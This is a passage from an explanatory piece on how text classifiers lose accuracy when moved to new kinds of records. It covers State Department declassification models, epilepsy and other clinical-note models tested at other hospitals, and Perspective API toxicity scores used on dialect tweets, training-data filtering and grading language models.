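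The three-way split, in which people read whatever the model is unsure about, guards against this only if unfamiliar documents get middling scores. The office-document classifiers often gave high confidence to pages that fitted none of their categories. An email could likewise score below 0.01 because it lacks the features that marked sensitive cables. Most emails would presumably be harmless, so overall agreement could stay high while the model missed most of the sensitive ones. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of the "declassify" pile for each type of record.

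By June 2024 the State Department had moved on to a pilot on a new data format called STARS files and was still refining the files model, according to its slides *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The slides also report that AI had reviewed 450,000 cables and that staff were designing a dashboard to monitor the model. They give no accuracy figures for the files.

The next account, the State Department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (March 2025), says the department had used the model on cables from 1999 and was continuing to "explore" its use on other records. As of December 2026, the department does not appear to have published accuracy figures for files, emails, or cables later than 1998, so nobody outside it can tell whether Stein's prediction about email was right.

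Such results might have come out in meetings of a committee of outside historians, which officials used to brief on declassification. But the department cancelled the committee's meetings for September and December 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025). The journalist Dillon Bergin has filed a request, *Auditing and testing of artificial intelligence FOIA programs*, for the department's internal audits of the declassification pilot.

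### Releasing secrets and withholding history

At the 2023 meeting, Jason Baron, a professor at the University of Maryland who supported the project, asked about the errors. He said that 98% accuracy would mean 20,000 mistakes in a million documents, and that one of them could put classified material on the front page of the *Washington Post*.

Baron's figure overstates the error he was worried about, because it also counts harmless cables that the model would have withheld, which people check anyway. In the 1997 test, the model wrongly marked 0.44% of all cables "declassify", or about 4,400 in a million. The department expects to review more than 650,000 cables a year by 2030, so the same rate would mean roughly 2,900 a year. Some of those would be reviewers' errors rather than the model's. The cables are also at least 25 years old, and the department runs further searches for highly sensitive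 material before it posts anything. Still, a release is hard to take back. An accuracy figure gives every error the same weight, whether the cable describes an old trade dispute or names an informant, and neither test measured how much harm the missed cables could do.

Wrongful withholding does less sudden damage and is harder for outsiders to detect, since a historian can't point to a mistake in a cable that nobody outside government has seen. The programme handles this error better because people read every cable before the department withholds it. In the check before retraining, they overturned about 13% of the model's "keep classified" answers. The balance between the two errors could be different in other uses. In September 2026, the US government announced plans to use AI to help redact documents for FOIA requests. *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* (Dent,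 2026) reported the concern that even more information would be withheld.

Stein answered Baron by asking whether the department should release nothing and keep the status quo. Stein admitted to having no great answer on the risk itself, but the point about delay is good. Human reviewers also make errors, and the department has never published their error rate. Charlston said the department can review no more than eight million pages a year, while the electronic records awaiting review are growing far faster than its staff. Delay can also release secrets, because records become public automatically at 25 years, and a cable that reviewers don't reach in time could lose its protection without anyone having read it. Stehle and colleagues list this accidental declassification among the risks that the model reduces.

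A conference panel that included a member of the Public Interest Declassification Board also agreed that the government and the public would have to tolerate a certain error rate, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025). The panel warned that even "six sigma" accuracy could leave thousands of errors a year. That standard usually means 3.4 errors per million, and the cable model's rate of 4,400 per million is over a thousand times higher.

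For cables, the model compares favourably with the status quo because its error rates have been measured and people still read the riskiest fifth. Delay is an even stronger reason to find a faster method for email, since people can't review 12 million messages a year by hand, but it isn't evidence that a model trained on cables would work. Reviewers would first have to label a good number of emails, including the rare sensitive ones, and the first large batches of classified emails come up for review within the next few years.

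## Medical notes: from one group of doctors to another

Medical researchers have trained a model on notes by one group of doctors and tested it on notes by another, a kind of test that is still missing for the State Department's emails. The most detailed test comes from the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) and concerns epilepsy, a disorder that causes repeated seizures.

### A model for epilepsy notes

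Doctors record each visit in ordinary prose, so a researcher comparing treatments has to read thousands of notes to find out which patients were still having seizures. *Extracting seizure frequency from epilepsy clinic notes* (Xie, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that does this reading. It answers three questions about each note: whether the patient has had recent seizures, how often they happen, and when the last one was. The first is a classification task, with the answers "seizure-free", "having seizures" and "unclear". Patients count as seizure-free if they have had no seizures since the last visit or in the past year, whichever is shorter. The other two are extraction tasks, in which the model copies out the words that contain the answer or marks the note as having none.

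Fifteen people labelled 1,000 passages written by eight epilepsy specialists, with three people reading each passage. The researchers then fine-tuned existing language models on 700 of these. On the remaining 300, the best classifier was right about 84% of the time, compared with about 92% for a typical annotator. The extraction model did as well as the annotators.

### The same model on other doctors' notes

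*Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts* (Xie, Terman and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the finished model on 100 notes by Penn neurologists who do not specialise in epilepsy, 100 by other Penn clinicians, and 100 by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan. All 200 Penn notes contained the word "seizure", and two of the researchers labelled them under the original rules.

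The table shows how often the classifier agreed with the human labels. The Penn percentages come from a later paper by the same group, *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* (Ojemann, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The Michigan figure follows from the fall of 0.12 reported in the 2023 paper.

| Authors of the notes | Seizure-free | Having seizures | Unclear | Classifier's agreement |
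|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy specialists, Penn | 30% | 62% | 8% | 84% |
| Other neurologists, Penn | 33% | 47% | 20% | 67% |
| Other clinicians, Penn | 30% | 35% | 35% | 52% |
| Epilepsy specialists, Michigan | 23% | 63% | 14% | about 72% |

People found the new notes nearly as easy to read as the old ones, judging by how well two annotators agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.82 on both the specialists' and the neurologists' notes, and 0.74 on the other clinicians'.

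Label shift explains part of the fall, since the model had only about 55 unclear notes to learn from, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Even a classifier that recognised every patient with seizures and never recognised an unclear note would lose only 27 points between the first and third rows because of the different mix. The actual loss was 32 points, or 29 by the 2023 paper's figures.

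Summaries of this work have been more positive than its results. The conference abstract *Natural Language Processing of Seizure Outcomes from Clinic Notes at Scale* (Xie, Litt and colleagues, 2022) reported that the models "generalized well" to non-epilepsy providers and to a second institution. Some of the extraction results support that claim, but the classification results do not.

### Why extraction held up at Michigan

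At Michigan, the extraction model's answers matched a human reviewer's on 89% of notes for seizure frequency and 87% for the date of the last seizure. The figures for Penn's specialists were 90% and 88%.

Copying a phrase takes less reasoning than classifying a patient. If a doctor writes that the last seizure was in June 2015, the extraction model only has to find those words. The classifier has to account for when the note was written, work out whether a year has passed, and apply the definition of seizure-free. The 2022 team reviewed 36 of the classifier's errors on specialists' notes and attributed 9 to reasoning about time and another 18 to too much historical or irrelevant information, such as an old seizure rate or a description of another illness.

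Non-specialists' notes contain more of this distracting material. A cardiologist may mention epilepsy in one line and spend the rest of the note on the heart. Xie and colleagues split each note into key sentences, which contain the answer, and surrounding text, then measured how closely each part resembled the training notes in wording and meaning. Classification errors were linked more strongly to unfamiliar surrounding text, and extraction errors to unfamiliar key sentences. The surrounding text also became steadily less similar in meaning to the training notes from specialists' notes to neurologists' to other clinicians'.

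Michigan's specialists presumably phrase the key sentences much as Penn's do, which would explain why extraction still worked well there. The researchers could not check this because privacy rules kept the Michigan notes at Michigan.

Extraction got worse at Penn when non-specialists wrote the notes. The average score for seizure frequency was 0.12 higher on non-neurologists' notes than on specialists', but only because 93% of the non-neurologists' notes gave no frequency, which the model is good at recognising. In notes that contained an answer, the overlap between the model's text and the annotators' was at least 0.11 lower for non-neurologists than for specialists. The Michigan scores may be inflated for the same reason. Two-thirds of those notes gave no frequency, so a model that always answered "none" would have scored 67%. The Michigan scores also come from a single run of the model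 and one reviewer, who judged its answers instead of labelling the notes beforehand.

The researchers also changed the step that picks out the relevant passage, because many Michigan notes lacked the section headings that Penn's software looked for. The new version captured all the necessary information in 85% of notes, and the information missing from the rest may account for some of the classifier's errors.

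Other models lost less accuracy on the neurologists' notes. Ojemann and colleagues gave written instructions to Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, and it got 76% right on these notes, about the same as on specialists' notes, but only 49% on the other clinicians' notes. (A 2026 review, *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care*, gives 74–76% for "epileptologist and generalist notes", which is wrong for the generalists.) *Task Aware Representations of Sentences Improves Seizure Freedom Classification in Data-Limited Settings*, a student poster from the same laboratory (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2023), reports 77% and 66% for a model that treats each possible answer as a separate question about the passage and was trained without labelled notes from either group. These figures are rough, with 100 notes per group, but they suggest that some of the original classifier's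 loss came from its design.

### The extraction model in Boston

A separate team, Fernandes, Cardall and colleagues (2024), reused the Penn extraction model at two Boston hospitals and got much worse results. In *Extracting Seizure Control Metrics from Clinic Notes of Patients with Epilepsy*, they ran it on notes from 5,658 visits, converted its answers into categories such as "weekly" or "one to four weeks ago", and compared these with questionnaires that the doctors had filled in separately. F1 was 0.38 for the date of the last seizure and 0.37 for seizure frequency.

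The Boston scores measured whether the final category matched what the doctor had said elsewhere. Penn's measured whether the model had found the right words in the note, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. One of the Boston researchers reviewed ten errors on the date of the last seizure. In six, the note contained no clear information. In the other four, the model appeared to have read the note correctly, but the note contradicted the questionnaire.

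Some of the answers were plainly wrong, though. When asked about the last seizure, the model sometimes returned "chair", "coat" or "his ketone levels". When asked how often seizures happened, it sometimes returned a drug dose, such as "2 tablets by mouth every 6 hours if needed". The Penn team had given the model only the part of the note on the patient's recent history. The Boston team gave it whole notes of several types, including medication instructions. The Michigan result therefore probably depended on someone first finding the right passage.

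### When transfer looks better in one direction

Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, tested transfer in both directions between two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Annotators read 1,400 notes from each hospital and recorded whether the note's author affirmed a diagnosis of heart failure. The best model was a weighted sum, like the film-review classifier described earlier, and used counts of words and phrases, diagnosis codes and medications. It had an AUC of 0.968 when trained and tested on both hospitals together. A model trained at Beth Israel also scored 0.968 at Massachusetts General, but one trained at Massachusetts General scored 0.927 at Beth Israel.

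The researchers suggest that the hospitals may classify heart failure differently or record different information. The Beth Israel test may also have been harder. The 1,400 notes from Massachusetts General came from 1,398 patients, while those from Beth Israel came from only 428, and the two samples had different mixes of diagnosis codes and medications. We would need the score of a model trained and tested at Beth Israel to distinguish a hard test from poor transfer, but the paper gives only the combined figure.

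*StrokeClassifier* (Lee, Schwamm and colleagues, 2023) allows that comparison. The team trained models to identify which of four causes led to a stroke, using the summary doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. The table gives their accuracy at Yale New Haven Hospital and Massachusetts General. The local figures are the range for four basic models, and the imported figures are for a combined classifier built from them.

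| Hospital where the test took place | Models trained there | Model trained at the other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Yale New Haven | 61–69% | 69% |
| Massachusetts General | 68–77% | 70% |

Comparing each model's accuracy at the new hospital with its accuracy where it was trained would give the wrong answer about which one transferred well. The Massachusetts General model did at least as well at Yale as Yale's own models. It scored lower there than at Massachusetts General, where most of its components scored 74–77%, probably because Yale's records were harder to classify. Yale's model scored 70% at Massachusetts General, compared with at most 69% at Yale, but the better models trained at Massachusetts General scored several points higher.

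The heart-failure study also involved a less obvious change of source. The researchers chose notes that were likely to mention heart failure, and then estimated an error rate of 1.6% for the hospitals' patients in general. That estimate is unreliable because it weights the error rate in each of four patient groups by how common heart failure was in the group, rather than by the group's share of patients. Every group's error rate was at least 7.4%, so the average cannot be lower than that, and the correct weighting gives about 8.5%. The true rate could still be lower, because a random patient is often an easy case, but the paper reports no hand check of the random sample.

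### Surgery notes and patients' questions

A model that identifies heart surgery procedures from surgeons' reports worked at least as well at two other hospitals as at the one where it was trained. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, trained it on reports from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus. The labels came from a national registry, where staff had already entered the procedures by hand. F1 on common procedures was 0.886 at the main campus and, at two hospitals in the same health system, 0.887 (Hillcrest) and 0.924 (Fairview).

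The hospitals differed in their mix of operations, with bypasses making up 35% of cases at the main campus and about 46% at the other two, and some surgeons worked only at the smaller sites. But the model classified the same type of document at every site, and a report of an operation has to describe what the surgeon did. All three sites also used the same registry definitions. The test covered only procedures that occur in more than 5% of cases, so it provides little evidence about rarer ones. On those, average F1 was only 0.30 even at the main campus.

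The model did worse on the oldest records. The researchers held out each version of the registry in turn and scored the model on a measure that combines precision and recall across thresholds. It scored about 0.97 or higher on the four later versions and 0.63 on the earliest. The researchers attribute the gap to changes in surgery, including replacing a heart valve through a blood vessel, and to changes in how the registry defined its categories.

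In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on questions that patients sent to one hospital in Guangdong, China, to sort them into eight types of request, such as renewing a prescription or explaining a test result. They then collected 497 questions from Haodf, a national consultation website, and had annotators label them using the same written definitions. The classifier's weighted F1, which counts common categories more heavily, fell from 0.680 to 0.582 (0.578 in the paper's abstract).

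The scores of two larger language models, which were given instructions but no labelled examples, fell further, from 0.585 to 0.389 and from 0.595 to 0.390. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models perform poorly when the platform changes. But neither model had trained on the first hospital's questions, so their scores may have dropped simply because the Haodf questions were harder to sort into these categories. If so, some of the small classifier's drop has the same cause. Training a classifier on Haodf's own questions would have helped to test this explanation. Both language models had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

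### How medical notes differ

A classifier can learn the quirks of a hospital's templates. In the heart-failure model, an empty pair of square brackets before "CHF" (congestive heart failure) counted against the diagnosis, while an empty pair of round brackets before the full name counted in favour. These marks come from questionnaires for new patients, and another hospital's form could use them differently. Standard instructions such as "tell your doctor if you have CHF" also caused false alarms. *Natural Language Processing for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures* (2026) found that its classifier relied heavily on the phrases "wish proceed" and "take operative", which have no obvious connection with the type of surgery.

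Doctors often paste an earlier note into a new one, so the same document can say both that a patient is having seizures and that the seizures have stopped. Both Penn papers list this as a limitation. It matters most for classification, because the model has to identify which statement is current.

A model that counts words can fail on abbreviations, because it treats "CHF" and "congestive heart failure" as separate pieces of evidence. Preparing the text can make this worse. The Boston epilepsy team removed special characters from their notes, and one of the model's answers was "34 gtc szmonth". The doctor presumably wrote that the patient had three or four generalised tonic-clonic seizures a month.

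Each specialty also leaves out details it doesn't need. At Penn, 36% of the epilepsy specialists' notes gave a seizure frequency, compared with 14% of the other neurologists' and 7% of the other clinicians'. A specialist might record a "focal impaired awareness seizure last Sunday, no convulsion" where another doctor would write only that the patient had a seizure on Sunday. No classifier can recover a fact that the doctor left out, so it should answer "unclear", but the Penn model's training included few examples with that answer.

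Patients differ too. When Lee and colleagues tested their stroke model on older records from Beth Israel, overall accuracy fell only from 74% to 70%. But strokes caused by large-artery disease made up 9% of cases there, compared with about 20% in the training data, and only 37% of the model's diagnoses of that type were correct.

These differences affect some models more than others. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (2026) tested models that assign diagnosis codes, first on records from a live trial at one hospital and then on records from a second hospital with a different documentation style. F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.12 for BERT and from 0.75 to 0.62 for BioMistral, a larger medical language model.

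### What a wrong label can do

The epilepsy, heart-failure, surgery and patient-question studies all used past records, and none reports harm to a patient, but they do document some effect on research results. Ojemann and colleagues used 84,675 notes to repeat an earlier study of which groups of patients were more likely to have seizures. They replaced the fine-tuned classifier with Llama 2, which is less accurate on specialists' notes, and still reproduced 10 of the earlier study's 11 significant findings. The exception concerned female patients.

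The death rate within 30 days of an aortic valve replacement was 1.55% according to the Cleveland model's labels and 1.57% according to the registry. For aortic valve repair, which the model recognised much less reliably, the rates were 1.30% and 0.81%. The researchers found no statistically significant difference, but a hospital that published the higher figure would overstate its death rate by more than half.

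Research is most at risk when the classifier's error rate differs between the groups being compared. Suppose that 30% of patients are seizure-free in both a specialist clinic and a general one. If the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on the specialists' notes, it will label 30.5% of their patients seizure-free. If its recall is 70% and its false-positive rate 20% on the general clinic's notes, it will label 35% seizure-free there, and the study will find a difference that doesn't exist. The repeat of the Penn study could not reveal this error, because all its patients had seen epilepsy specialists.

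Such models could harm patients if hospitals use them in care. A doctor who relies on a wrong "seizure-free" label might leave an inadequate treatment unchanged. How doctors try to prevent another stroke depends partly on what caused the last one. They might prescribe anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat or recommend a procedure for a narrowed neck artery, so a wrong label for the cause could lead to the wrong treatment. Xu and colleagues propose sending prescription renewals to a fast-track queue, where a message about a new symptom, misread as a renewal, might get too little attention. They say a trial in a working clinic would have to come first.

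## Toxicity scores: from online comments to dialects, training data and chatbot answers

Two people may well disagree on whether a comment is offensive, because that can depend on who wrote it and who is reading, whereas they would usually agree on whether an epilepsy note describes a patient who is still having seizures. Since 2017, a free classifier called Perspective API has given any short text a single toxicity score. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built it for online comments. Researchers then used it on tweets, on web pages used to train language models, and on the text those models generate. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

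### What Perspective was built to do

An API is a service that other programs call over the internet. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a number from 0 to 1. The classifier learned from comments on forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, according to a fact sheet in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Online workers, who saw the text but no information about its author, labelled each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" or "not toxic".

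Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. But the instructions to raters let them call a comment toxic if it met either condition, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) of research that used the tool. The training data also changed over time. For a rebuilt version, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, used 38 million labelled records drawn from the texts that customers were sending to the service.

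*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) explains that Jigsaw intends the toxicity score as a probability. The classifier rates a comment scoring 0.7 as more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but the first comment is not necessarily nastier.

Welbl and colleagues call these probabilities calibrated. But calibration depends on the sample used, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw scaled the scores on a set in which half the comments were toxic. If a forum differed from that set only in its share of toxic comments (label shift), and that share was one in a hundred, a comment scoring 0.8 would have only about a 4% chance of being toxic.

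The fact sheet lists supporting human moderators and giving feedback to commenters as examples of intended uses. It rules out fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals. Conversation AI, the research project behind the tool, said on its website that "the models make too many errors" for automated moderation and would wrongly flag comments that resembled earlier toxic ones.

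Jigsaw's model did well on its test set, and the team had checked the raters' labels, but users soon found that it gave high scores to harmless comments that named a group of people, such as "I am a gay man". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training set, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. The classifier had learned to treat these terms as signs of toxicity, and a test set made from similar comments would not have exposed this. Jigsaw published the failure and worked to correct it. By the fifth version, the classifier treated such terms much more evenly, at least on artificial test sentences.

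### Tweets in African American English

African American English is a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people speak. Some words that are rude in other dialects are harmless in it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared Perspective's scores for pairs of sentences with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 0.06, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless, scored 0.95.

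To measure the problem on a larger scale, Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that online workers had labelled. They used a separate program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. The table shows how often the classifiers gave a label to tweets that the raters had not given that label. "White-aligned" is the researchers' term for language typical of white Americans' tweets.

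| Training collection | Label wrongly given | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Accuracy alone would have hidden the difference. The first classifier was right on 94.3% of the dialect tweets and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Most dialect tweets in that collection were presumably labeled "offensive", so mistakes on the few harmless ones hardly affected the accuracy for dialect tweets.

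The true gap was probably larger, because these rates are calculated as if the raters' labels were correct. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues asked online workers whether each tweet could offend anyone. For dialect tweets, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". The share fell to 33.1% when workers knew the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they knew the author's likely race. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, much of the bias appears to have come from raters not knowing the tweet's dialect or the author's race.

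Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern in classifiers trained on five collections of labelled tweets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. One classifier flagged 17.3% of tweets from people who mostly wrote in African American English as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets from people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. Another flagged 17.8% and 8.0% as abusive, respectively. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the figures don't show how many were flagged wrongly, and some of the difference could reflect how often people in each group swear. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same offensive word, most of the gaps shrank but did not disappear.

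These classifiers did not include Perspective, but Sap and colleagues checked its scores in December 2018 and found that they rose with the probability that a tweet was in the dialect. The correlation (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one) was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections but only 0.06 in a large random sample of tweets. All these figures are out of date, since they describe simple classifiers and a version of Perspective that Jigsaw has replaced. However, Welbl and colleagues still found in 2021 that tweets in the dialect were more likely to get a toxic score.

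Similar problems appeared in other languages. Nogara et al. (2023) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than text in any other language they compared, even when the texts were random Wikipedia summaries. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Many comments have no single right label. In the survey reported in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, all else being equal. Using a classifier for a new group of readers can therefore cause concept shift even if the comments are identical.

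### Filtering training data

Language models learn to write from huge collections of web pages, and they also learn the insults in them. One remedy is to score every page for toxicity and drop those above a threshold. Welbl and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tried this with Perspective on C4, a large collection of English web text, and trained a separate language model on each filtered version. The last column shows how often a model given harmless text produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, as judged by Perspective.

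| Highest score kept | Share of C4 documents kept | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% |

Perspective rated only about 0.6% of C4 documents at least as likely toxic as not (a score of 0.5 or more). At its strictest setting, the filter removed more than 100 other documents for each of these.

The researchers then measured each model's loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next piece of a text. The strictest filter raised the loss to about that of a model a third of the size trained on unfiltered text. Having less training text may explain some of the increase, although the researchers saw no sign that the models had started memorising the smaller collections.

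Filtering raised the loss more on tweets in African American English than on white-aligned tweets, although the unfiltered model was already worse at the dialect (5.53 against 4.77), which made up only about 0.07% of C4. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about female actors. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and its loss rose most after filtering.

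Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern without filtering a web collection. They used four methods to make GPT-2, a 2019 language model, less toxic, all based on public comments with toxicity labels from Jigsaw. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability. A method that steers the model with a toxicity classifier multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another method, at its strongest setting, raised perplexity on dialect tweets from about three times that on equivalent white-aligned tweets to almost 400 times.

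Human judges found that all the treated models strayed from the topic more after a prompt in the dialect than after a white-aligned one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage came from moving from comments to tweets, but both groups of prompts were tweets, so that move doesn't explain the difference between them. The researchers also relied on Perspective to decide which tweets were harmless, so they probably left out some harmless dialect tweets that it wrongly flagged. The models may have done even worse on those.

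### Grading what models write

The standard toxicity test for language models used to be RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. A model continues each opening, the Perspective classifier scores the continuation, and any continuation that scores above 0.5 counts as toxic. Welbl and colleagues point out that this applies Perspective to a different kind of text from the forum comments it was trained on.

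To check the scores, people rated 300 continuations from each model, with at least three raters for each text. For the untreated model, continuations with higher scores tended to be rated more toxic. The scores and ratings broadly agreed on which methods reduced toxicity most. But after the strongest treatments, most continuations that scored above 0.75 were false positives. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

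As a model writes fewer toxic sentences, the classifier's precision would fall even if nothing else changed. A developer who keeps lowering the model's toxicity score will then mostly be removing harmless text, much of it about minorities.

The scores also exaggerated differences between dialects. The most strictly filtered model produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of white-aligned prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave its continuations an average toxicity of 0.02 for the African American English prompts and 0.04 for the white-aligned ones. With 100 samples per group, the human ratings are too imprecise to show which group was more toxic, but they don't support the gap in Perspective's scores.

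The test caused some errors by cutting each continuation off after 20 tokens (words or parts of words), so "assistant" could end up as "ass". In another test, by British and Dutch researchers, Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of posts that quoted or referred to hate speech to denounce it, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. Perspective could likewise give a high toxicity score to a chatbot answer that repeats an insult to explain why it is hurtful.

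The models in the 2021 study only continued a text. Chatbots today follow instructions and rarely insult anyone unprompted, so the few high toxicity scores they get are probably even less reliable than the high scores in that study.

### When the classifier changes and the documents do not

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, with good reason, because slurs and coded insults change. But users could not stay on an old version, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update.

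Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by sending old texts to the service again. In the scores published with RealToxicityPrompts, which date from before September 2020, 21,744 sentence openings counted as toxic. In February 2023 the number was 11,676, which is 46% lower (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 openings dropped below the threshold, and 232 rose above it.

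The update also changed rankings. HELM, a public benchmark, stored toxicity results for 37 language models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, only about six months after the benchmark began, the main toxicity figure changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd.

Copying scores from earlier papers is risky for the same reason. The newer version usually gave lower scores, so a researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and compared it with published scores for older methods could see an apparent improvement even if the new method had no effect. The published comparison of one method, UDDIA, with older methods used copied scores. UDDIA's score on a measure of its most toxic outputs fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and it looked worse relative to the older methods after Pozzobon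 and colleagues rescored every method.

The newer classifier may have given lower scores because it corrected false positives. That would be an improvement for a moderator but still a problem for a researcher comparing results across years. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend recording the date of every score and rescoring all the texts in a comparison together. They also suggest that benchmarks keep a fixed control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control set's results change, the classifier must have changed.

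### How 241 papers used the tool

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of research papers and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they obtained the full text of 397. Of these, 229 used or studied Perspective, and the team found another 12 by tracing toxicity datasets to their original papers. The first author sorted all the papers by hand, mostly from the passages around each mention of Perspective, and read the whole paper when those passages were unclear.

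| Main use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to test or compare with others | 83 |
| Grading language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of the tool itself | 18 |
| Total | 241 |

As a check, the team had a language model sort the same papers. It agreed with the first author on 97.2% of decisions about whether a paper belonged in the review, but on 80.3% of decisions about the type of use. The team then reread the disputed papers and changed three labels. The total is fairly reliable, but the counts for each use are approximate. The filtering category also seems to be broader than its name suggests, since the review lists AustroTox under it, a dataset of Austrian comments for detecting offensive language.

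In 140 of the papers, researchers used Perspective to produce other findings, so its errors became part of their results. Some used it to measure things it was not built to measure. When one team compared its scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. Others chose a threshold without giving a reason or reporting it. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which Jigsaw's documentation did not mention. Jigsaw did not publish who the raters were, so outsiders could measure a bias but could not tell whether it came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

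The review's most serious criticism is that researchers used the same tool to label training examples, filter data and evaluate the finished models. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless sentences. If a second classifier has the same error rate and makes its mistakes independently, only 0.25% of harmless sentences will be wrongly flagged by both. If researchers check the first classifier's labels by running it again, it will repeat its mistakes, and the full 5% will seem to be correctly flagged.

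### One sentence through the loop

Suppose a web page contains only the sentence "I saw his ass yesterday", and Perspective gives it a toxicity score of 0.95, as it did for Sap and colleagues.

One team builds a training set by labelling every text that Perspective scores above 0.5 as toxic. The sentence gets that label, and a new classifier trained on the set learns to flag it. When the team tests the new classifier against Perspective's labels, flagging the sentence counts as correct.

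Another team uses Perspective to filter web pages for training a language model. Welbl and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and the page scores far above all three, so the filter removes it. "I saw him yesterday" scores 0.06, so it passes at 0.2 and 0.1 but not at 0.05. When the filter removes many pages like the first, the model sees less of the dialect and is worse at reading and writing it.

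The team then uses Perspective to test the model. If the model writes the sentence, the test records it as toxic, so a model that avoids the dialect gets a better score, and the team concludes that the filter worked.

Nobody appears to have traced a real sentence along this route, and Hartmann and colleagues describe their evidence for the loop as qualitative. But researchers have carried out the individual steps. Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective because it most closely matched the automatic test they would use afterwards. To filter a model's output, they used a separate classifier so that the same tool would not both filter the output and test it. That classifier was trained on Jigsaw's public comments, however, so it probably shared some of Perspective's errors. People found the false positives by reading the output.

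### The case for a shared measure

Researchers had good reasons to use Perspective. It was free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. A shared score let laboratories compare their methods at a time when some prominent language models had no published test in common. Having people label text for every study would have cost far more and exposed more people to abusive text.

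Jigsaw was also more open than most companies. It published Perspective's failures with identity terms and ran a public competition to reduce them. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness makes Perspective's faults unusually easy to find, and that closed competitors may be no better. They cite a comparison on real social-media posts in which Perspective detected hate speech poorly but still beat academic models. Filtering also had benefits, since human raters agreed that the methods Welbl and colleagues tested made models less toxic.

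The weakest part of this defence is the claim that scores are comparable, because scores from different years could come from different classifiers. The makers' warnings are a stronger objection, but mainly to websites that deleted comments automatically. Conversation AI invited researchers to explore the tool, and neither its warning nor the fact sheet mentions filtering training data or grading language models. Many researchers continued using the scores for these purposes after Welbl and colleagues published their results in 2021, when they had less excuse.

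### What replaces it

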